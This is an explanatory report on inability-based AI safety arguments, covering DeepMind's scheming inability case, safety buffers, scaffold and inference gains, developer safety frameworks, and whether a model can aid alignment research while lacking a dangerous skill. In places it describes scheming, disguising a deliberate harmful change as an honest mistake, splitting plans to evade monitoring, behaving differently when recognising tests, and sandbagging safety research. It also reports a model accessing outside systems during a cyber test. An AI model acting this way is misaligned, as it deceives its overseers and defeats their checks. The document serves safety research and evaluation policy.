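Google DeepMind applied an inability argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 2025 safety case by Phuong and colleagues. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. It relies on the model having limited stealth, which is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and limited situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it and how.

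The argument has two premises. A scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people to cause severe harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, and the developer does not have to show that its goals are good.

A safety argument is stronger when it relies on the model lacking at least one of two required skills than when it relies on the model lacking a single skill. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks enough stealth and 90% sure that it lacks enough situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reviewer can be 99% sure that at least one skill is missing. But if a single repair, such as adding long-term memory, could supply both skills, that confidence may be much lower after the repair.

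The reviewer also has to believe that severe harm requires both skills. If they are only 80% sure of this, the argument justifies about 79% confidence in its conclusion, however good the tests are.

Barrett and colleagues examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and for being open about some of the ways it could fail. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

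DeepMind did not establish that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed ordinary checks without any skilled deception and took effect before anyone could stop it.

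CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm (losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). Both incidents were accidents, but a scheming model could try to make a deliberately harmful change look like an honest mistake. Getting such a change approved might take more skill than causing harm by accident, but the model would need to get past the checks only once, which may take much less stealth than deceiving its overseers for months.

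The reviewers also could not tell which system the case covered, because DeepMind did not specify whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and safeguards. Long-term memory might help a model learn how its overseers work, and tools might let it act where nobody is monitoring it. A test of the language model alone would not cover these possibilities.

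DeepMind also gave no justified period for which the case would remain valid. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem, because the company was working to improve many of the skills whose absence made the model safe. For example, a useful assistant needs some situational awareness, such as knowing what system it is working in and what its users want. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind explain what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

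### When the argument is sound

A weakest-link argument can still be right. If a harmful plan requires a skill that the model lacks and nobody can supply during the relevant period, the missing skill prevents the harm. A developer has to show that the skill is necessary and that the model would still lack it after any repairs a likely attacker could make, and has to give the claim an expiry date.

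Whether a capability is necessary depends mostly on the plan and only partly on the model. Testers should look for other ways to cause the same harm, as the reviewers did with CrowdStrike. They also have to consider whether a human accomplice or an ordinary program could do the missing part, so the answer can differ between threats.

Whether a skill is necessary also depends on how much of it a plan requires. The reviewers accepted that situational awareness matters for safety, but they thought DeepMind's sources did not show that "basic" awareness was the right minimum for severe harm. If a plan requires less than the developer assumes, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

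To test the repairs that people could afford, a developer has to decide which people it is worried about. An amateur might be able to pay for a public scaffold and a few long runs, while a government could buy specialised data and employ a team of engineers. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget results help judge what people with few resources could do, and high-budget results help judge what well-funded groups could do. A score at one budget covers only part of that range.

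The number of attempts also matters, because attackers can try again. Suppose a model fails a test 12 times out of 12. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, since a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $50,000.

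The test should also include repairs aimed at the model's specific weakness, such as better memory for a model that forgets earlier decisions. The claim should list the repairs tested, so that others can tell when a new repair is one it doesn't cover.

An expiry date limits how far into the future the developer has to predict. METR's judgement about OpenAI's models, for example, covered only the next six months. Redwood suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly the same. The developer tests the model under cautious assumptions for one period, then tests it again when scaffolds or training methods improve. Clymer and colleagues also want a new assessment before anyone extends the deployment window.

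A safety claim that rests on what a model cannot do should expire on a set date, or sooner if something happens that could make it false, such as the release of a better scaffold or new memory system, or a sudden improvement by a similar model. Someone has to watch for these events and have the authority to withdraw the model. Safety buffers and rules for retesting put parts of this into practice.

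Customers create a further difficulty by building systems that the developer has not tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that uses an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They conclude that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that AI developers do not currently provide these to customers. If a developer did provide one, the company would have to check whether it still applied to the model with the company's own tools, documents and memory added.

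Even a quick withdrawal may come too late. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems for the robotics company: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the model's capabilities while the claim is still in force, and code that has already reached customers. Switching off the agent would stop it from writing more code but would not remove a flaw from robots already in use.

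## How safety rules allow for repairs made after testing

A developer that expects other people to improve its model after testing can leave what Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. It picks a capability level below the one it considers dangerous and restricts access once a model reaches the lower level. A model just under that level should then stay harmless even if someone repairs it.

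### A buffer of two years

Davidson and colleagues describe the buffer in terms of test results, but a developer can also express it in compute by using the compute-equivalent gain (the increase in training compute that would match a repair). Suppose an unrepaired model becomes dangerous when trained with 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, and the best repair is worth a 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations could then be just as dangerous after the repair. Protections therefore have to start at 10²⁶ calculations, one twentieth of the level at which an unrepaired model would be dangerous.

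If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes log 20 / log g years to grow 20-fold. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years covered by a 5-fold buffer | Years covered by a 20-fold buffer | Years covered by a 400-fold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
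| 4-fold | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

At Epoch AI's rate, a 20-fold buffer requires protecting the largest models about two years before a model without repairs would be dangerous. The last column shows the result if two 20-fold repairs multiplied fully, though Davidson and colleagues doubt they would.

The two-year figure is rough, because the 20-fold gain comes from particular tests of older models and growth may have changed since 2024. Training methods also improve, so each year it takes less compute to train a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which compute and training efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold increase in all. At that rate, a 20-fold buffer would last 1.4 years.

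A buffer in compute could still be useful to regulators. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government could find large training runs by monitoring access to AI chips, but would not notice a repair that uses little compute. Lowering the compute threshold 20-fold would extend the rules to models that people might repair, but also to many that nobody ever makes dangerous.

Developers have usually built buffers into their pass marks instead. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. These marks are low because a model that succeeds one time in ten may need only a modest repair to become reliable.

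Even a low pass mark can miss a model that lacks one skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of common memory flaws in software. With the Project Naptime scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original 5% score is far below a pass mark of 50%, so the buffer would not have triggered a warning.

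Barnett and Thiergart explain that a buffer assumes a model will show a weaker, related ability before the dangerous one, and that testers will have time to notice. If one missing skill holds back both abilities, a repair can unlock both at once. Jagged models are especially likely to have this problem.

### Gains that do not come from the model

Many safety rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data its developer used to train it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that this assumption is becoming less reliable. They describe three kinds of "non-model gain", meaning an improvement that needs no advance in the underlying model.

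Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs. A Qwen model with only four billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used a method that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

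Testers can miss inference gain because they have to stop adding computation at some point, and a user with more money can add more. Inference gain also weakens the common safety strategy of keeping the strongest models private and putting safeguards around them. If extra computation lets a public model match a private one, an attacker doesn't need to get past the private model's safeguards.

Systems gain is the improvement that comes from better tools, prompts and scaffolds, or from fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer can test the scaffolds it has, but thousands of outsiders will try others after release, and anyone can copy a working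 design once it is published.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised equipment. For example, a spy agency might give a model its private list of software flaws. The developer cannot test the model with that list and may not know what is on it.

The gains from specialised assets, such as classified data, are very uncertain. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues as evidence that specialised data can be worth a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. The closest figure in that review is an estimated 1,700-fold gain on one mathematics test, for a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues list this gain more cautiously in their summary, as more than 67-fold. Scientific papers are also a poor guide to what classified data would add.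 Few people hold such assets, so this gain matters mainly for judging what governments could do.

Goemans and colleagues expect other gains to matter later. A model in a robot body could act physically, and a model that keeps learning could change after its test. Large numbers of interacting agents might also do things that no test of a single model would reveal.

### What an attacker could get in a given time

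These gains make it very hard to determine the most a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues therefore favour a narrower question, which they say developers increasingly ask: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?"

Suppose a developer is worried about an amateur with $2,000 and three months. AISI paid about $10 for each long attempt at its cyber tasks, so the amateur could afford around 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the amateur would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A test for this threat must therefore detect success rates of 1% or lower, at least for tasks where one success is enough and the amateur would recognise it.

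The time limit matters as much as the money, because the amateur could adopt any scaffold that someone publishes during the three months. The developer therefore has to allow for scaffolds that do not exist at the time of the test. A criminal group with a year and several engineers could also build its own scaffold, since AISI's researchers needed only two weeks to improve theirs.

Testers can meet this standard only for some attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a government can. The most capable governments keep their abilities secret, so a developer cannot know how good its testers have to be. The standard also covers only what people could get from a model, not what it might do by itself.

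### What the rules require

AI companies have written their own safety frameworks, and developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares how these rules deal with repairs. "Effective compute" combines training compute with improvements in training methods.

| Rules | Repairs to include in tests | What leads to a new assessment | Allowance for later improvements |
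|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Some headroom, plus informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific list | A report every three to six months; extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No fixed buffer |
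| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | New frontier models, much stronger agents, or major changes in access or features | Treats each result as a lower bound; no fixed buffer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | Regular tests, and tests of models with exceptional gains | An alert level meant to give warning before the next test |
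| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning that match likely attackers and expected uses | Material changes to the model or its use; usually every six months for a company's most capable models | A safety margin that covers improvements after the assessment |

Anthropic's rules have become less specific over time. The first version, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. A sixfold buffer would be too small for many of the repairs in the 2023 review, some of which helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

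Anthropic had trouble following these rules, according to an October 2024 review in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In one area of risk, the company did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. Some tests also left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk from these gaps was low. It dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because testers had been rushing.

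The policy that followed, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dealt with repairs more directly than the current one does. It required a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds, even if the model had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure what the improvements added. It also left a safety margin in case customers fine-tuned a model through its service, or thieves stole one and improved it.

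Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July version, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, with evidence about what the models can do and how the company limits the risks. Anthropic does not commit to testing any particular scaffold, tool or kind of fine-tuning. This lets testers adopt new methods quickly, but an outsider can't tell from the policy alone which repairs they tried. A better scaffold from another company does not trigger an extra report, so up to six months could pass before the next one.

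OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a model at its strongest settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best scaffolds available. OpenAI regards any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. It reassesses a model when it opens the model to fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features.

These triggers are all things that OpenAI does itself. For improvements made elsewhere, OpenAI promises to keep track of new elicitation methods and reassess its tests "as needed", with no deadline. A fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" risk level also ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. This makes a repair easier to overlook, because the experiments with password-locked models showed that a few examples can bring out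 a skill that ordinary tests miss.

Some of OpenAI's danger levels take tools into account. For cybersecurity, the "Critical" level covers what a model can do with tools attached, so OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as Critical because of what it can do "with the right tools and access". A weakness that a tool can repair is therefore no reason to lower the model's rating.

In August, when OpenAI thought Astra might reach the Critical level, it introduced monitoring for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests. This works like a safety buffer, since the protection begins while the danger is still uncertain.

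eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its safety framework. The incident suggests that testers who give a model the best tools may create a dangerous system themselves, so they need strong containment in place before the test begins.

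Google DeepMind and the EU both allow for later improvements more explicitly. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it had replaced these fixed intervals with regular tests and an alert level. The EU Code comes closest to the standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, because it requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. It also requires monitoring after release. Companies still have to decide how large their safety margins should be, and Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody can yet calculate this well.

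### Four ways to keep up with repairs

A developer can try to test its model with better repairs than any user will have. It has versions of the model without safety training, full access to fine-tuning and more computing power than most attackers. However, the post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies leave versions trained for a specific dangerous task out of their tests. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was little evidence that it did so. OpenAI did test such versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

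The testers' advantage shrinks with time, because they can use only the repairs available on the day of the test. It mostly disappears if the model's weights become public. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers would then be in essentially the same position as the testers, and that theft of the weights has the same effect as release. A safety argument that relies on the testers' better access therefore also depends on the company keeping the weights secure.

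Retesting can catch repairs that appear later. If a model is tested every six months, a scaffold that appears at a random moment will go untested for three months on average. More frequent tests shorten that gap but leave less time for each test, as Anthropic found. OpenAI tries to manage this by running automated tests often and saving slower studies, such as laboratory work with experts, for models that need a closer look. One reason OpenAI gives for testing more often is that its models sometimes improve without a major new training run.

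Alternatively, a developer can retest when a better scaffold appears. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media. This would catch a published scaffold soon after its release, but not one that a criminal group or government keeps secret. Retesting has to be fast because it starts after the repair exists. If the weights are public, the developer can respond to a bad result by warning people and changing the next release, but cannot withdraw the model.

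Monitoring can reveal private repairs, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can see the requests and answers. If a customer's scaffold started probing a hospital's network, the company could limit the account or switch off a feature. Davidson and colleagues think good monitoring could reduce the need for large buffers and exhaustive tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead.

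Monitoring is weaker when an attacker splits a plan into harmless-looking steps or spreads it across several companies' models. The developer also can't monitor a model that people run on machines they own or rent. Cloud companies that rent out machines could check who their customers are or look for unusual bursts of computation. Goemans and colleagues consider this promising mainly when several warning signs appear together. They acknowledge serious problems with privacy, law and cost, and a large attack may not use enough computation to stand out from ordinary business.

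Limiting access prevents some repairs altogether. A company can refuse to let unknown customers fine-tune a model, or reserve a powerful security tool for people it has vetted. Limiting access prevents fine-tuning as long as the weights stay private, because fine-tuning requires either the weights or a service that can change them.

Limits on tools and scaffolds are much easier to get round, because users can supply both themselves, as the Incalmo researchers did. If a company removed its built-in web search, a customer could connect another one within hours. Once the weights are public, users can also fine-tune the model, and no limit on access remains.

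Developers therefore have to base the decision to publish weights mostly on tests done beforehand, with the largest buffer they can justify. After publication, the remaining protection is outside the model. Goemans and colleagues, for example, mention a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. This screening works regardless of which model or scaffold a person used to design the DNA.

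### Whether broader rules are worth the cost

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model limits what any repair can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, so regulating the strongest models may already cover most of the danger. Some of the best recent evidence supports this. In METR's comparison, elaborate coding products did no better than simple scaffolds, and in the Toolformer experiment, the smallest models gained almost nothing from most tools.

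They reply that danger also depends on how many people can use an ability. A repair may not improve on the best available system, but may still let a cheap public model do what only a frontier model could do last year. They add that simple additions tend to matter less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools can matter more. So a strong base model is a reason to keep looking for repairs after its release.

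The objection about cost is harder to answer. Thousands of companies build products on AI models, and most of these products add nothing dangerous. Testing them all would be wasteful, so Goemans and colleagues would concentrate on the few companies whose systems are significantly more capable than the underlying model, especially in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. They admit that finding these companies is difficult, that rules for whole organisations can turn into box-ticking, and that licences could protect large companies from competition.

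Some of these measures take far more effort than others, so they can be judged separately. Watching public leaderboards and retesting a model when a much better scaffold appears would take a small team and some computing time. Monitoring every cloud customer would require new technology and probably new laws. The evidence that a scaffold can suddenly repair a model is strong enough to justify the easier measures now. The case for the harder ones depends on how often such repairs make a dangerous task possible, which nobody has measured well. Goemans and colleagues put better measurement first among their recommendations.

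## When the missing skill is also needed for alignment research

An AI company has reason to want a model that is capable but not yet dangerous, because the model could help with alignment research that could make later models safer. This works only if the model stays harmless while it helps. If its abilities are uneven, it may be harmless only because it lacks one skill.

### The window between useful and dangerous

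*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up building more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety work, which lets them use more capable AI safely. Carlsmith expects that if AI helps only with building more capable AI, people will quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless they slow development a great deal.

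Carlsmith calls the best period for this safety work the "sweet spot", when the leading models are capable enough to improve safety radically but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. Because the definition includes countermeasures, people can extend this period without changing the models, for example by making the world's computers harder for a rogue AI to break into.

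Suppose capability were a single number, with models becoming useful for safety work at 60 and dangerous at 75. If capability rises by 10 points a year, the window between those thresholds lasts 18 months. Countermeasures that raise the danger threshold to 85 extend it to 30 months. But if AI-driven research triples the pace of progress, the original window shrinks to six months.

Carlsmith admits that the plan could fail in several ways. Models might become dangerous before they become useful, or companies might move too quickly through the period when models are useful but not yet dangerous. People might also fail to get good safety research out of models that could do it, because such work is hard to judge. Finally, models may develop the skills for capability research long before the skills for safety research.

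### An argument from one missing skill

Some people doubt that there is a window at all, because any AI capable enough to help with alignment would also be capable enough to take over. Jaggedness suggests a reply. It has four premises about some skill S:

1. Causing a catastrophe requires S.
2. The model lacks S.
3. Alignment research does not require S.
4. Nobody supplies S while the model is in use.

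If all four hold, the model cannot cause a catastrophe, however much its research ability and other skills improve. The window lasts as long as the model lacks S.

The results for the example model, with skill scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, depend heavily on which skills research needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four skills and research requires only the three strong ones. Under the product rule, the model scores 0.81 for research and 0.08 for catastrophe, so it can help with research while having little ability to cause a catastrophe. If research also requires the fourth skill, the model scores 0.08 for both and is nearly useless as a research assistant. Raising that skill to 0.80 raises both scores to 0.65.

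When research requires S, the researchers have their own reason to supply it. S is the weakest skill in their project, so repairing it helps the most. They can also repair it more easily than most attackers could, because they have the weights, a budget and permission. Nobody on the project has to intend harm, since adding a better memory, for example, looks like ordinary engineering.

Alignment research might require less of the missing skill than causing a catastrophe does. If research requires a score of 0.40 and a catastrophe requires 0.70, a model repaired to 0.50 could do the research but not cause the catastrophe. But engineers can rarely choose how far a repair raises the score. For example, with better memory handling, GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games jumped to nearly 100%.

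Testers also have to keep checking that S is still missing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The table applies the argument to four skills that a developer might hope to rely on.

| Candidate for S | Does research need it? | Does danger need it? | How cheaply can people supply it? |
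|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Yes, for projects that last weeks | Yes, if the model acts alone | Cheaply for one long task; unproven over months |
| Reliability over long tasks | Yes, but it can tolerate some errors | Yes, especially if one error would expose the plan | Cheaply where each step has a check |
| Research judgement | Yes | Not much, if a person supplies the goal | Cheaply for choosing experiments; not yet for choosing questions |
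| Knowledge of its own situation | Some | Yes, if the model has to evade its overseers | Often with a sentence of text |

None of them satisfies all four premises.

### Memory and reliability

An alignment project might run hundreds of experiments over two months. An assistant that forgot which ones had failed, and why, would waste much of its time. A model hiding something from its overseers for that long would need the same kind of memory to keep its story consistent.

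Researchers would probably add memory even if they could manage without it, because it saves time and money. In games that Astra solved both with and without the better memory handling, ARC Prize found that runs with it were about 3.7 times as fast and used roughly half as many tokens.

Reliability is a slightly better candidate for a skill to leave weak, because alignment research may need less of it than a covert attack does. A failed experiment wastes some computing time but can be rerun, whereas a failed step in a secret plan may alert the people watching. But more reliability still saves researchers computing time, and they are already building scaffolds to supply it.

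*The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system that divides a research project into stages, including generating ideas, planning, running experiments in isolation and writing the report. A controlling program manages several coding agents at once and checks the work at each stage against a list of requirements. Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that reliable research depends on this coordination as well as on the underlying model.

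The same coordinating software works across different fields, models and measures of success. This makes it useful to scientists, but it also means that a scaffold built for research could make a model more reliable at other long projects, including harmful ones.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Judgement looked like a more lasting weakness, because success is hard to check. *TastyBench* (2025) divides a researcher's judgement, or "taste", into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem worth working on, and tactical taste, which is designing good experiments and interpreting the results.

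*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The research problem was fixed in advance. The model chose an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI processor, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so a model could not score higher just by writing better code.

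Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model that matches that standard with half as much experimental computing counts as having twice the experts' taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 processor-hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. The uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be much smaller. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

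By this measure, the taste of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores on the tasks have not accelerated in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months. The pace of improvement is therefore uncertain, but a safety argument can no longer rely on models being bad at choosing experiments.

Choosing between research proposals has been much harder to repair. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' ratings matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than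 guessing.

Baig and colleagues tried several repairs that needed few resources. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but most of the other models did not benefit consistently. Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models and not others. The models often used the examples as a source of shortcuts, such as a particular researcher's preference for certain techniques.

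Removing the question that each proposal answered worked better. The models had given too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions warned against this. The change raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, which would add only about three points to a model's overall score. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 already reached 69%, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think that future models could catch up with people.

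There is no sign, though, that general progress has repaired this skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the test cannot rank the models precisely.

Nobody has tried very hard to repair this weakness, either. In a comment on the forum post about *TASTE*, a reader argues that the test understated what both the researchers and the models can do. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The researchers could discuss their ratings, so an obvious next repair is to let several copies of a model debate the proposals.

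The harder problem is that there is no answer key. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but they also differed on how well techniques would work and how to weigh importance against practicality. A developer can train a model to predict what experts prefer, but if the experts are wrong, the model will learn their mistakes.

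Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political economy. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The split is less clear in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work researchers later published. The models matched researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test measures similarity to human researchers' work more than quality, because a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

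A model's weak judgement about research questions does little to prevent harm. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank already has a goal and can tell whether the attack worked. A model seeking power would need some strategic judgement, but it would not have to know which alignment problems matter most. A model could therefore become dangerous before it is good at choosing safety research, which is what Carlsmith fears.

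### Leaving the judgement to people

Researchers can work around a model's weak judgement by making the judgements themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten problems that public tests already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

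The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures in small open models and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The people who built the tests had already decided that deception mattered and how to detect it, so the agents did not have to. A better score on a deception test does not prove that a model is honest, so somebody still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing.

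A person can also direct the model throughout a project. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study covered a single task with a measurable goal, but it shows that a better model can speed up research while a person directs it.

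For now, AI models still need a lot of human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

This division of labour limits how much AI can help. Suppose choosing questions and interpreting unclear results takes up a fifth of the time on an alignment project. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Capability research may have an advantage, because researchers can settle more of its questions with a test score. If judgement takes up a twentieth of the time there, the same help makes the work about 6.9 times as fast.

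Alignment research also includes problems that nobody knows how to score. Baig and colleagues mention forecasting the risks of future systems and working out what a model believes. People who need AI help with these problems have a strong reason to repair the AI's judgement, even if that takes much more effort than adding memory.

### What a model knows about its own situation

A research assistant needs to know some things about its situation, such as which files it may change and who is giving the instructions. It does not usually need to know whether it is being tested or how its overseers monitor it. Alignment research makes these two kinds of knowledge hard to separate, because the work includes designing monitors and tests, and a model that helps improve a monitor has to read how it works.

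Supplying such knowledge can take a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line explaining that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers just one task.

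Some models also recognise tests without help. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test. The audit linked those signs to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether treating a situation as a test made the model behave better or worse.

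It is already doubtful that the model lacks this skill. A model that behaves differently in tests could also hide how good its memory or judgement is, so tests may not show whether it lacks those skills either. Carlsmith raises a related worry, that a model seeking power might do safety research badly on purpose while doing other work well.

### Models that build their own tools

In the examples so far, a researcher, customer or attacker made the repair, but a model that writes good code can also repair itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs in an isolated environment. For each game, Astra kept notes and built programs to read the board, track the rules, search for moves and plan ahead. In longer runs, it wrote small libraries of code for a single game.

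In one game, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way through, then added one for the combat rules and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Engineers had previously built scaffolds like this by hand. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It saw no sign that Astra had tried to leave the isolated environment.

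Repairing a gap becomes cheaper when a model can do it itself. Suppose engineers take two weeks to build a scaffold and are paid $20,000. If a model can write a similar one during the task for $50 of computing, the repair is 400 times cheaper, and people who couldn't have hired the engineers can afford it. As models get better at coding, repairing their other skills gets cheaper. A model that is strong at coding and weak at memory may therefore have its weakness repaired sooner than one with the opposite profile.

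The premise that nobody supplies S requires that the model not supply it either. A developer could rely on this premise only by limiting what the model can write, run and save. Those limits would also make the model a worse research assistant, because researchers use coding agents for their ability to write and run programs.

Self-repair has worked best where the model gets quick, exact feedback. Astra, for example, could compare each prediction with the next state of the game. The models in TASTE, however, had no way to check their rules for judging proposals, and some settled on poor shortcuts. Models may therefore repair their own memory and reliability long before they can repair their judgement about which questions matter.

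### Keeping a repair inside the research project

Supplying the missing skill doesn't have to close the window everywhere. For example, a company could give a model long-term memory only on a research project, where the model has no internet access and staff read what it stores. They could delete the memory when the project ends. Customers would still use the version without long-term memory.

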